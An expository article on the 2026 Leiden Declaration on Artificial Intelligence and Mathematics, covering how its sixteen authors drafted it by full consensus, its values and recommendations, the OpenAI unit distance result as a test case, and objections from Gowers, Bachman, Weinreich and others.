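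The authors addressed the question of representation by consulting widely before publication and letting anyone sign afterwards. Consultation could bring in views that the group lacked, but commenters had no vote on the final wording, and the Declaration thanks them without naming them. Signatures showed how many people agreed with the finished text, but signatories could not change it.

Signing extended the Declaration's support well beyond the authors' circle. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* has recorded 4,440 names, including people at institutions in Beijing, Osaka, Mexico, Argentina and Ecuador, some of them doctoral students. This is good evidence that the authors' concerns were shared beyond a few European and American departments. It is much weaker evidence about what most mathematicians think, because the list does not include those who read the text and disagreed, or who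 never heard of it.

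## Eight months of drafting: scope, consultation and consensus

The authors finished the Declaration later than they had hoped. They spent a long time deciding what kind of document to write, and they would not publish until all sixteen accepted the whole text.

### The timeline

The authors have not released their drafts, so the timeline depends on what they said in interviews and blog posts.

| Date | Event |
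|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | The workshop ends and drafting begins |
| 28 October 2025 | Harris announces the project on his blog |
| February 2026 | Ochigame mentions a planned "declaration of ethical principles" in an interview |
| Early spring 2026 | The authors miss their hoped-for finishing date |
| By about the start of May 2026 | They are discussing when to release the text |
| May 2026 | The date to which the text describes AI and mathematical practice |
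| 2 June 2026 | Publication |

The authors have not said when they circulated the early draft on which outsiders commented, so it does not appear in the table.

After the workshop, the authors probably did much of the work remotely, since they were spread over five countries. Portegies mentioned that some of them signed off their emails with pictures of tulips.

The Declaration's emblem, a tulip, began as a joke about a deadline. Portegies told the Lorentz Center that the authors had hoped to finish before the tulips bloomed, which in the Netherlands mostly happens in April. They missed the date, but he thought that the suggestion, made by one of the co-authors, had helped the process along. The tulip represents the Netherlands, where the workshop took place, and for Portegies it also came to represent the group's "bottom-up decision making".

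In an editorial in its May newsletter, the International Mathematical Union, the worldwide body of national mathematical communities, said the drafting took six months (IMU, 2026), whereas the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* gives eight. Eight is right if the work lasted until publication. The editorial otherwise follows the Declaration's own account of its origins almost word for word, so the IMU may have copied the figure from an earlier version. Six months of drafting from the workshop would have ended in mid-March.

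The text must have been nearly finished by about the start of May. Harris wrote in *"There's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* (2026), a blog post about the press coverage, that the authors had discussed the timing of the release for more than a month before they settled on 2 June. None of them knew in advance that OpenAI would announce its unit distance result on 20 May. Many newspapers still led with that result, and Harris complained that casual readers would take the Declaration for a response to it. The authors could still have changed some wording in the last two weeks, but they had chosen the subject and most of the argument long before.

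### Description or recommendations

On the day of publication, Harris wrote that the process had taken "a bit longer than anticipated" while the authors considered different options for the declaration's scope. Portegies told the Lorentz Center about the main alternative, a purely descriptive document to make people aware of the "ins and outs" of using AI in mathematics. At times he thought that opinions in the group might be too far apart for recommendations, and that it should perhaps write this document instead.

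There was a good case for writing a description. People who disagree about what to do can often agree about what is happening. Nobody had elected the sixteen, and a description would not have told other mathematicians how to work. It would also have reflected the workshop accurately. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center in February that participants had reached no consensus on how the value of different mathematical skills would or should change.

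But a description would have gone out of date quickly. In July 2026 Gowers wrote that the Declaration's first threat, unreliable proofs, already seemed less of a problem than it had at the workshop, because the best language models made things up much less often and automatic formalization kept improving. He had just used Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean. Advice to disclose which tools you used stays relevant longer, because it applies however good the tools are.

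Ochigame said in the same February interview that the workshop's organisers were also preparing a short report on its main conclusions. A descriptive declaration might have duplicated that report.

The authors seem to have made recommendations mainly out of urgency. Portegies said they felt they "had to make a statement as a field". The Declaration warns that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit in harmful technologies, and anyone who believes that would find description alone inadequate. Recommendations also give journals and funders something to adopt, which a survey of opinion would not.

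The disadvantage of including recommendations is that each one gives readers another reason not to sign. Gowers did not sign because the text made "confident assertions and recommendations" about which he felt uncertain. He might still not have signed if the recommendations had been left out, since he also had doubts about some of the assertions.

A statement of principles would have been a compromise between the two, and Ochigame's description of the project in February suggests that the authors may still have had one in mind. The final Declaration combines these approaches. It sets out five values and five threats, and makes more than twenty recommendations. Most of the recommendations are a few sentences long, which probably made agreement easier. For example, the authors could recommend that papers include a section on the tools used without settling exactly what it should contain.

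### The rule of full consensus

"We did this the hard way," Ochigame said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, explaining that the group decided to publish only when it had reached full consensus, after gathering feedback and debating every point in detail. All sixteen authors therefore had to accept every sentence before any of the text appeared.

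Under majority voting, nine authors could have adopted a clause over the objections of the other seven, who would then have had to sign it or leave. The authors could also have signed only the parts they agreed with, as judges sometimes join only parts of a court's opinion. That would have allowed bolder passages, but readers would have had to work out who endorsed each one. With full consensus, a journal or a government can treat any sentence as the position of all sixteen.

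Reaching consensus takes time. Suppose that each author, independently, has a 95% chance of finding a given sentence acceptable. A majority vote would almost never reject the sentence, but all sixteen would accept it only about 44% of the time. Real authors are not independent, and they can persuade each other or reword the sentence until it passes, but that takes a lot of discussion. Ochigame told Sloman that no other writing process in Ochigame's experience had involved "so much debate for such a short text" (the Declaration is 11 pages long).

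Ochigame made a weaker claim to Leiden University, saying the group had reached consensus "on the main points". The two statements are compatible if accepting a text means being willing to publish it under your name. An author can do that while disliking some of the wording, or while agreeing with a sentence for different reasons than a colleague.

In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), Harris used "consensus" more loosely still. He wrote that by August the Declaration had come to represent "something of a consensus among mathematicians", meaning that it had wide support. He assumed that most people who endorsed it agreed with it "for the most part", a lower standard than the authors set for themselves.

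A group can also reach full consensus because the people who disagree leave, and it is unclear whether that happened here. Harris wrote in his Columbia University column that sixteen participants began drafting at the end of the workshop week, which suggests that the membership never changed. However, they were an "open working group" according to the Leiden Declaration website, and some other workshop participants probably contributed without becoming authors. Those participants may only have sent comments, or they may have dropped out because they were busy or could not accept the direction of the text.

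### How the rule may have shaped the text

A veto usually makes a text more cautious. If one author objects to a claim, the others can drop it, weaken it, or turn it into conditional advice. Several phrases in the Declaration look like results of this process, though this can't be confirmed without the drafts.

The clearest case is formalization. Alper and Dahmen were both committed to it, but Harris wrote in his August post that formalizing mathematical research is "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". The Declaration asks individual authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", and suggests that organisations might insist on formal verification "when appropriate". Alper and Harris could both accept this because it leaves open how often formalization is appropriate. But even an enthusiast might have added the condition, since formalizing a paper can still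 take a lot of work.

The authors were similarly careful in what they said about whether mathematicians should use AI at all. In his June post, Harris quoted the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had listed reasons many people consider language models "a fundamentally unethical technology". Harris agreed with every claim on the list and believed that most of his co-authors did too. Chiang's article appeared the day after the Declaration, so the group never considered his sentence, but if Harris was right about his colleagues, a majority might have voted for something like it. The Declaration says that some tools and developers will align with its provisions and others will not, and asks mathematicians to "consider this" when they decide what to use, if anything. Alper's lab, which had relied on commercial systems, could follow that advice without changing its methods.

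The preamble states that recent AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. The "may" probably reflects disagreement among the authors. When a reader of Harris's blog argued that AI combined with formal checking was transformative, Harris replied that the authors had different opinions on this and that he did not think the word was at all appropriate. The "may" may also reflect professional caution, since several of the authors study the history of science or computing, and historians are generally reluctant to announce a new era while it is happening.

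Elsewhere the Declaration avoids a dispute by describing the link between proving theorems and general reasoning as other people's "assumption", without saying whether it is true. Portegies was less guarded in the Dutch newspaper NRC, where he referred, in Harris's rough translation, to "the fact that, as AI improves in mathematics, its general reasoning skills also improve". He may have been summarising the companies' view, since he told Cursor that AI's limitations were even greater outside mathematics. The drafters did not have to settle the question to object to what companies do with the resulting models.

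The Declaration also names no AI company or product, although Ochigame, one of its authors, individually criticised OpenAI's unit distance result in the press release for closed access and inadequate attribution. General language is easier for sixteen people to agree on, and it stays relevant longer when companies release new models every few months.

A veto can also make a text longer, because an author can withhold consent until the others add something. This may be why the Declaration covers so many topics, from how to write a useful paper for a referee to public computing clusters. It mentions military uses and mass surveillance in four places. Harris cared strongly about these issues, and wrote in August that he expected formalized mathematics to accompany the development of autonomous weapons. But the other authors may have cared just as much, in which case nobody had to insist on including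 them.

Some passages are blunt. The Declaration tells policymakers "Don't believe the hype", accuses AI developers of "simply violating copyright protections", and urges organisations to demand that mathematicians continue to publish in peer-reviewed venues. Gowers, a long-standing critic of the journal system, wrote that he could not support that last recommendation, but he was not an author and so had no veto. The rule softened claims on which the sixteen disagreed, but where they agreed, the text could be much blunter than the average mathematician would have liked.

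### The consultation

Outsiders commented on an early draft, and Portegies said the group went through several versions. When Terence Tao signed, he described the declaration as the product of "months of community input".

The authors have not published a list of the people they consulted, the number who replied, the comments or the changes they made in response. They have not said how they chose the readers or whether anyone at an AI company was among them. The London Mathematical Society's notice, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, mentions only consultation "with an international group of researchers". It is therefore impossible to tell whether outsiders changed any of the recommendations or mainly improved the wording.

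The best-documented outside readers are at the IMU. In *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Sorger, 2026), the union's secretary general announced its endorsement to member organisations and wrote that its Executive Committee and Committee on Publishing had followed the Declaration's development closely. Both committees therefore knew about the drafting, but his statement doesn't show that they influenced it.

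Sorger's editorial in the IMU newsletter suggests that any influence was limited. He thought it unrealistic to expect every useful partnership with industry to fully meet academic standards of openness. The Declaration is stricter, and tells mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect its values. If the IMU asked for more flexibility, it did not get it. Sorger endorsed the text anyway and wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

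He also said that some reactions had already shown why the Declaration was useful. The newsletter was still in preparation in the last week of May, so he may have meant reactions from people who read the text before its release. If so, at least some early readers disagreed with parts of it.

A *Nature* editorial on 18 June endorsed "both the declaration process and its conclusions", according to the Leiden Declaration's *News* (2026). The authors continued to invite feedback through the website after publication.

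The consultation seems to have missed an objection that later caused a dispute. The Declaration states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Gowers objected that no human deserved credit for the solution to the unit distance problem, and Harris reported that Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, had declined to endorse the Declaration partly for the same reason. Harris wrote on his blog that this had "unexpectedly" become the first really controversial point. His surprise suggests that few early readers had raised it. They had probably seen the draft before OpenAI's announcement, when no machine had yet produced the proof of a famous theorem.

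## What the authors agreed on, and the objections to it

The Leiden Declaration sets out five values, describes five threats to them, and bases its recommendations on both. Most of its critics accept the values, at least in part, but disagree about which ones are worth defending and how.

### Five values and five threats

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists five numbered values and says that AI threatens each of them. It also lists five numbered threats, but these don't always correspond to the values with the same numbers.

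| | Value | Threat | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof gives the highest degree of certainty, and an understanding of why a result is true | AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments, both in prose and in formal code, which puts pressure on reviewers | Close for certainty, but the loss of understanding comes under threat 5 |
| 2 | Specific authors take credit for results and answer for their correctness | Models return ideas without citing the people behind them, and developers exploit licences or violate copyright to get training data | Close for credit, but copyright is a separate complaint |
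| 3 | Arguments are transparent, and nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand them | Institutions may reward the use of AI for its own sake, and researchers without access to it lose out | Poor |
| 4 | Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper | Close |
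| 5 | Expert communities build up understanding and decide for themselves what to study | Companies may steer research towards problems that suit automation | Close |

The third value is about whether people can check a proof, while the third threat is mainly about jobs, grants and recognition. The two are loosely connected through access, since someone who can't afford a good model may be at a disadvantage in both. The authors cover the more direct dangers to transparency when they discuss unreliable proofs and results announced without a paper. *After Leiden*, an article in the Canadian Mathematical Society's CMS Notes, lists among the Declaration's remedies a requirement that results be checkable without proprietary access. The Declaration states this as a value, but none of its recommendations explicitly makes it a rule.

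In *The Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics*, an online discussion among category theorists, Baez (2026) urged colleagues to sign the declaration but found its passage on the threat to incentives "a bit complacent". He argued that university administrators, large journal publishers and the military had distorted mathematicians' incentives long before AI companies did, so he wanted to improve the current system as well as defend it.

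The authors base their concerns about war, mass surveillance and environmental damage on a duty to care for other people and the environment, which is separate from the five values. A reader could therefore accept everything in the table and still reject this part of the Declaration.

### Recommendations for mathematicians

The Declaration has 23 recommendations: eleven for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit research funders, and four for policymakers. Some of the recommendations for individuals are easy to accept, such as staying informed about new tools, helping science journalists and welcoming researchers from other disciplines, but others would change the way many mathematicians work.

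The authors want papers to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", covering language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. They leave its exact form open because they expect it to change. They also want referees to disclose any use of AI. Portegies told the Lorentz Center that when researchers hide their use of AI, other scientists cannot check or reproduce the steps that led to a result. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) worried most about authors who would hide their use of AI to avoid criticism from their peers.

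A paper on sphere packing, which appeared within days of the Declaration, shows how detailed a disclosure can be. Two of its authors had combined two existing methods but seemed to get a weaker bound than the best known. The third, inspired by OpenAI's unit distance result, independently asked GPT-5.5 Pro to improve the bound. The model proposed the same combination of methods and proved a better bound by letting a parameter called the rank grow, which the other two had not yet tried. The three then worked together to verify the proof and posted the complete log of the ChatGPT conversation. Baez, who quoted their statement, was happy that they had followed the Declaration. However, one of the three used a pseudonym, which makes it harder to hold that person responsible for the result.

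Responsibility for a published result "remains exclusively with the human authors", even if they used automated techniques. They are responsible for the citations as well as the proof, so they can't blame a model for an invented reference. The rule is hardest to meet for people who cannot follow the proofs they submit. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to check them. He proposes a stricter test than the Declaration does, that nobody should publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

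The authors also reserve credit and responsibility for humans. At a minimum, this means journals should not list a model as an author, a policy Harris believes most already have. It could also mean that some human always deserves the credit for a discovery, which is much easier to dispute. The authors add that AI may obscure the "collective human labor behind a result", so they may have in mind the many people whose work a model draws on. They ask mathematicians to actively search for these sources, and to say so in the paper when they cannot trace them.

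When no small or non-proprietary tool is good enough for a task, mathematicians should consider whether following the Declaration's values is worth delaying the result.

The recommendation that could harm an individual most is to evaluate the ethical consequences of research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", because leaving a project can damage a career. The authors let each person decide what counts as harmful. They also recommend that mathematicians enter only external partnerships that respect the Declaration's values. The consequences of research can be very hard to foresee. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) cites the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, but cryptographers now depend on the field. The authors partly allow for this difficulty by asking people to judge only as well as they can.

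### Recommendations for organisations, governments and companies

The Leiden Declaration recommends that mathematical organisations develop guidelines on AI, support research laboratories independent of industry, and help mathematicians get legal advice when they work with companies. It also recommends that funders consider its values when they assess joint projects with industry. Its recommendations on training data and on journals have caused the most argument.

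The Leiden Declaration says that material "should not be used as training data without consent", and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. An opt-out is a weaker standard than consent, because it lets developers use any paper whose author hasn't objected, even if the author never noticed the clause. The opt-out may be meant as a minimum for contracts with publishers, but the declaration doesn't say so.

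The Leiden Declaration also says that organisations should demand that mathematical results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Press releases and blog posts may support these publications but cannot replace them. The declaration does not mention preprints here, but the authors presumably do not object to them.

The Leiden Declaration asks policymakers to strengthen legal protections for authors, consult experts instead of relying on press releases, regulate the AI industry, and pay for public computing infrastructure. The request for legal protections is one sentence long and does not specify which laws should change.

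The authors wrote a short essay for AI companies instead of a list. They point out that mathematicians have no formal role in corporate decisions, and explain how companies use mathematics for publicity and training. They also acknowledge why some mathematicians accept the industry's jobs and money when universities are short of both. They end with one request, that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet at least the standards in the rest of the Declaration. This includes letting employees and contributors speak openly about company policies. Because the request is about collaborations, it might not apply to a company that relied on its own staff and models.

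### The unit distance result as a test case

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a useful test of what the Declaration's recommendations require, although the company announced it before the Declaration appeared and so could not have been trying to comply.

| Provision | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose tools and computing | Partly | OpenAI credited an AI model and released the prompt, but withheld the model's name and full chain of thought |
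| Make the proof easier to review | Yes | Alon and colleagues wrote a shorter version that people had checked, and formal proofs followed |
| Find and credit earlier work | Belatedly | People added references after the model had produced its proof |
| Let others check the argument without proprietary tools | Yes | Anyone with the training can read the proof, although nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the model |
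| Get consent for training data | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed what the model trained on |
| Publish in a peer-reviewed venue | Not at first | OpenAI announced the result on its own website |
| Keep credit with humans | Unclear | Alon and colleagues attribute the result to the model |
| Enter only partnerships that respect the Declaration's values | Unclear | The authors do not define a partnership |

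Ochigame was harsher about disclosure, telling the New York Times that OpenAI had "disclosed nothing" about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or computing resources (reproduced in Simanaitis Says, 2026). The claim is right about the training data but too broad overall, since OpenAI's site now includes the prompt and some figures on computing. The Declaration does not specify how much a company would have to release, because its authors left the form of disclosure open.

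OpenAI did better on outside review, which the authors suggest organisations might require before submission. The company gave several mathematicians early access, as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports, and published their reactions. The formal proofs give further reassurance. *Beyond the Library* compares its own version with an independent one of roughly 33,000 lines by a system called Aleph Prover. But both assume the same two older theorems without proving them in Lean, so readers still have to rely on the published literature for those theorems.

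The recommendation on human authorship is harder to apply because the Declaration's wording allows two readings. Alon and colleagues write that the theorem "is due to an internal model at OpenAI". If credit for a discovery must always go to humans, these nine mathematicians broke the rule. If the rule only prevents journals from listing a model as an author, they followed it, since they put their names on their own version of the proof.

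A reader of Silicon Reckoner asked Harris whether a human author who cited the unit distance result would violate the Declaration. Harris replied that it would depend on whom a journal identified as the author, if one published the paper. The recommendation on attribution seems to give a simpler answer. Under it, authors must credit the sources that made their result possible, so they should cite the proof regardless of who or what found it.

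It is also unclear whether the nine should have helped. Their paper made the proof easier to trust, which benefited OpenAI as well as other mathematicians. Harris complained in *"There's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* that they had missed an opportunity to engage with the public's urgent concerns about AI. But the Declaration encourages mathematicians to explain AI-assisted results in their own subfields, and the nine did this unusually well.

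### Gowers on credit

On 26 July 2026, Gowers published his reasons for not signing. He agreed with almost all of the recommendations for individuals and was "very glad" that the Declaration existed. His main doubt was whether mathematicians should fight for all of its values if AI keeps improving.

Gowers began by imagining a future in which AI can read the literature and solve many of the problems it finds there, and software formalizes the solutions so that nobody seriously doubts them. He argued that there would then be nothing for a human to take credit or responsibility for. The proofs might be hard to follow, which would be a real loss, but by then a language model might explain them in as much detail as anyone wanted. Anyone who still thinks this future is a threat needs another reason, such as that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics. Gowers was reluctant to rely on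 that, because preserving the fun would mean getting results far more slowly so that a tiny fraction of the world's population could enjoy finding them. He suggested that people might get used to theorems that belong to nobody, just as they accept that most stars have no name.

He thought the unit distance result already raised the problem, even though people had explained the proof and the model had used difficult mathematics that people had created.

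Even supporters of the Declaration found this difficult. In an admiring blog post titled *The Leiden Declaration*, Dahlgren asked who should count as author of the solution to Erdős problem 1196. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem after Liam Price prompted it, and several experts then verified the proof. Dahlgren thought it would be misleading to name only the experts.

Harris replied in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to decide politically who can be an author. He cited large particle physics teams that have had to make their own rules. One decided in 1988 that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, and another required authors in 1994 to contribute twelve hours of work a week. Harris thinks an author must intend to be one, so if a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof, the blocks would not be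 its author. He also pointed out that courts spent decades considering who was responsible for the Bhopal gas leak, and nobody suggested that the tank was.

The example of the blocks does not really answer Gowers. Harris took him to be saying that AI should be eligible for authorship, but in his post Gowers argued only that no human should get the credit in such cases, and the fallen blocks have no human author either. The Bhopal example is more useful because it separates responsibility from credit. Someone can answer for a published paper even if nobody deserves credit for finding the proof. This still matters when software has formalized the proof, since a person may have to check that the formal statement means what it should. The Declaration would be easier to defend if it treated credit and responsibility separately, but its recommendation on authorship puts them in the same sentence.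 In August Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner that the authors had begun to discuss a collective response.

Gowers was more worried about losing mathematical culture than about losing credit. He imagined a pandemic that killed every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, so reviving the subject would take decades. He feared that AI could have a similar effect if people no longer had a reason to spend years becoming experts. To prevent this, he would give most of the credit for an AI-generated proof to whoever digested it and explained it to other mathematicians.

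This is close to the Declaration's fifth value, which includes understanding and expert judgement. Gowers would protect it by giving up part of the second value, the ownership of results. The Declaration does not discuss what to do when its values conflict like this. Such conflicts may become more common, Tao explains, because AI can advance one goal of mathematics without the others. In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students and helped to build a community, so mathematicians could use one goal as a rough measure of the others. Tao also wants to give less prestige to the first person to solve a problem and more to those who explain and referee proofs, yet he signed the Declaration. Gowers's proposal about credit therefore need not be a reason to reject the Declaration.

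### Gowers on training data, journals and unreliable proofs

Gowers raised two objections to the recommendation on training data. The first was practical. Mathematicians now share almost all their work through arXiv, and he argued that once a paper is on the internet, its author can hardly ask developers not to train on it, so the recommendation could affect only the few papers that never appear online. He also asked what right developers infringe. Mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers, so he argued that anyone who objects to a machine doing the same needs a reason for not wanting machines to get better at mathematics.

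The authors do give such a reason in their essay on industry, where they warn that companies train general-purpose models on mathematics and then sell some of them for uses such as warfare and mass surveillance. Portegies told the Lorentz Center that in the worst case, your mathematics could serve military purposes "you never signed up for". A human reader could also misuse a paper, but a company can sell a model trained on it to millions of customers. Gowers accepted that people might reasonably worry about mathematical ability carrying over to more dangerous kinds of reasoning.

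His practical objection is harder to answer. Posting a paper publicly does not mean agreeing to every use of it, but a better journal contract would do little to control how the copy on arXiv is used. Authors would probably need new laws, or developers who voluntarily respected their wishes. The Declaration's one sentence to policymakers on authors' rights is too brief to solve this problem.

Gowers also could not support the recommendation on peer-reviewed publication. He thought that journals now add not much more than "a little extra mark of prestige", and that it would be a benefit if a flood of AI-generated papers made the current system unsustainable. He did not want a free-for-all, since badly organised mathematics could also destroy the culture he valued. He expected that something more innovative would have to replace the journals.

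The best argument on the other side is Tao's, that a correct, readable proof contributes to its field only when other mathematicians digest it and use it, which authors and their tools cannot do for them. Editors and referees do some of this work now, mostly without credit. Tao would allow AI to filter out poor submissions but does not believe journals can do without human referees. The Declaration also does not commit mathematicians to the existing publishers, because a new kind of peer-reviewed venue would satisfy it. But its authors offer no way to find enough referees, so they have not shown that the system they want to keep can survive.

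The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Gowers's view that unreliable proofs have become less of a problem. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had funded this test of their own models, and that some of the money went to research grants for the referees. But AI produced far harder results later in the year, which suggests that the test did not overstate the models' ability by much.

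In a June interview with Vels (*AI in math*, 2026), Portegies was still warning about convincing but incorrect proofs. Such proofs will matter less as formal checking spreads. The authors' related concern about pressure on reviewers is likely to last longer, because it does not depend on the proofs being wrong. Tao expects an "era of proof abundance", in which even correct, well-written proofs arrive faster than people can referee and absorb them.

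Gowers was also less worried than the authors about companies taking control of research. He doubted that a company that produced a lot of dull mathematics could use its money to persuade mathematicians to find it interesting. In his experience, mathematicians point out what a model cannot do, and companies then try to make it do that. But the Declaration's argument is mainly about jobs and funding. If universities are short of money, a company can steer research by paying for the problems it prefers, without changing anyone's taste.

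### Bachman on culture and values

In *The Leiden Declaration*, a blog post from June 2026, Bachman, a professor of mathematics and computer science, argued that the authors had described mathematicians' values well but that the declaration's recommendations did more to preserve the culture of mathematics. Bachman thought that trying to keep a culture unchanged through a large technological shift usually fails.

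Bachman used citations as an example. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but they do not usually cite everything those results depend on. If AI produces most new theorems, later papers will increasingly cite AI-generated work, and the human results underneath will be several steps further back. Human mathematicians will then get less credit, even if every model cites its sources perfectly. Bachman suggested that mathematicians might have to accept this in return for faster progress, since proven mathematics belongs to humanity as a whole.

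The authors' recommendation on attribution would only partly keep older human work from losing credit. They ask mathematicians to credit the sources that "made a new result possible", which could include more than the theorems a proof uses directly. But no paper can cite all the work it builds on, and older human work has always dropped out of reference lists as later mathematicians built on it. AI would make this happen much faster, and nothing in the Declaration would prevent it.

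Bachman also criticised the suggestion that the Declaration's values may be worth a delay. He asked what would happen if the choice were between human understanding and having a proof at all. If the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote, had 10 billion lines, a machine might find it and check it formally, but a person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than 300 years. He asked whether mathematicians should reject such a proof and, if not, what role it should play.

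The Declaration gives no direct answer, although its values suggest one. The authors say that proofs provide both certainty and understanding, but this proof would provide only certainty. Tao would call it incomplete, even if a proof assistant had verified it. When he signed the Declaration on its website, Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wrote that the fundamental goal was "to enlarge and enrich human understanding of the mathematical universe". For Tao and Ellenberg, understanding is the purpose of mathematics, so protecting it is more than a defence of professional customs. Mathematicians could still use the theorem while they looked for a proof that people could follow.

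Bachman's last complaint was that the declaration described AI's dangers to society without mentioning its broader benefits. He also thought it oversimplified the industry, since Anthropic had resisted the US Defense Department's use of its model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The declaration does acknowledge enthusiasm about AI's potential for mathematical discovery, but it says almost nothing about benefits elsewhere. Ellenberg counted himself among the optimists about AI in mathematics but thought that optimism was "no reason to ignore potential negative consequences". That is a good reason to list the dangers, but it doesn't explain why the authors left out the benefits.

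Bachman wanted new ways to recognise human contributions and new standards for publication and tenure. The authors are more open to change than he suggests. They expect the form of disclosure to evolve, and they ask newcomers to help adapt the field's values as well as respect them. But they propose few new institutions apart from public laboratories and computing infrastructure.

### Critics who wanted stronger action

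Other mathematicians thought the Declaration was too weak. In an essay he first drafted in late July 2026, Weinreich argued for total opposition to the use of AI in mathematics. He called the Declaration an "opt-in political statement" that left its signatories "generous room for interpretation".

He argued that a mathematical paper mainly certifies that its author has practised mathematics and fully understood a piece of it. In his view, writing is essential to reaching that understanding, so a paper written by a model has little value to mathematicians even if its theorem is important. He did not think people could make up for this by digesting AI-generated proofs, since models can do that too. He compared the result to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters'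 moves.

Weinreich therefore wanted departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. Journals could let anyone who showed that they fully understood a result become one of its "co-owners", even after publication. Another critic, Tasmin Chu, told mathematicians not to "work with, benchmark, or collaborate with AI companies", according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The Declaration permits such work if the partnership respects its values.

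Windows on Theory replied to Weinreich that mathematicians who care about applications cannot ignore discoveries made with AI. It also asked whether an AI-free paper could cite a result found using AI. Allowing such citations would mean that AI still shaped the work of people who avoided it, while banning them would cut those people off from a growing part of the literature.

Weinreich is right that the Declaration leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but a stricter text would almost certainly not have won the full consensus the authors required. The looser wording also allowed people with opposite views to sign. On the Declaration's website, Ellenberg's optimistic comment appears a few places below one by Nolwenn Le Quellec, a doctoral student in France, who wrote, "I reject AI as none of its advantages outweigh the harm."

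## How the first 150 signatures were gathered, and what a signature means

The Declaration came out on Tuesday 2 June 2026, with a press release, an endorsement from the IMU and a website where anyone over 15 could sign it. News reports that day put the number of signatories anywhere from 37 to more than 150. None explained how the first names had been collected, and the authors may not have collected any in advance.

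### The launch

Leiden University published the news at 10:00, and other outlets had permission to publish from noon, Leiden time, according to Silicon Reckoner. The New York Times, Science and Scientific American ran articles that day, so their reporters had presumably seen the text beforehand. Sloman wrote in Scientific American that the IMU "plans to endorse" the Declaration, although the union announced its endorsement the same day.

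The press release included statements from six people outside the working group. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, called the Declaration "wonderful". He wrote that he thinks about mathematics without using AI, and compared mathematical ideas to children, who need years to grow. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University was more hopeful about AI, which he thought could become "a powerful partner in mathematical discovery". Jeremy Avigad expected the text to help mathematicians decide "how, when, and whether" to use the new tools. Kevin Buzzard wrote that mathematicians should find technology companies' sudden interest in their work "quite striking".

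The other two statements were warnings. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, pointed out that inaccurate AI-generated drafts are easy to produce and that later papers may build on their errors. Her statement does not mention the Declaration. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's Committee on Publishing, saw "fantastic possibilities" in AI as an honest research assistant, but thought most of what was happening was "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

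Leiden University published a milder version. It kept only Scholze and Goldberg from the six, and cut Scholze's remark about avoiding AI. It replaced Ochigame's criticism of OpenAI with a comment from Ochigame about reaching consensus. The full release opened by asking what happens when a proof is the work of "a proprietary AI model that academic researchers cannot access", but the university changed this to "an algorithm that no one fully understands". The change turned a criticism of companies for keeping their models secret into a description of a difficulty with the technology itself. The university still reported the authors' call for governments to regulate the industry.

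### Press coverage

The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) focused its report on three words in the Declaration's advice to policymakers. The Star republished the report as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, and Phys.org used almost the same headline. AFP connected the Declaration with SpaceX and Anthropic, which had both just moved closer to stock market listings. Harris told the agency that the main AI companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investors.

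Harris also complained about a video OpenAI had released the week before, in which Terence Tao praised the potential of its products for research. He called Tao very generous but thought it unhealthy to keep treating one person as the voice of mathematics. Nine days later, in a column for Columbia University, Harris listed Tao's support for the Declaration among the signs that it had succeeded.

The lowest signature count appears only in The Next Web, so the mistakes in its article matter here. The Next Web said in its headline that the world's mathematicians were telling AI companies to stop using their work without permission. The Declaration does object to such use, but it addresses its recommendation on this to mathematical organisations. The Next Web also gave the wrong day of publication and wrote that the Declaration cites AlphaProof, an example that comes from Sloman's article.

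Coverage spread beyond Europe and the United States. A survey by Leiden University lists articles in India and China, and describes the discussion on social media as mostly supportive. One person in that discussion planned to spend the first week of a class on the Declaration.

### The first day's signatures

| Source | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 37 | "verified signatories on its first day" |
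| Gizmodo | More than 130 | "signatories by the time of publication" |
| AFP, in The Star | More than 150 | "professors from across the world" |

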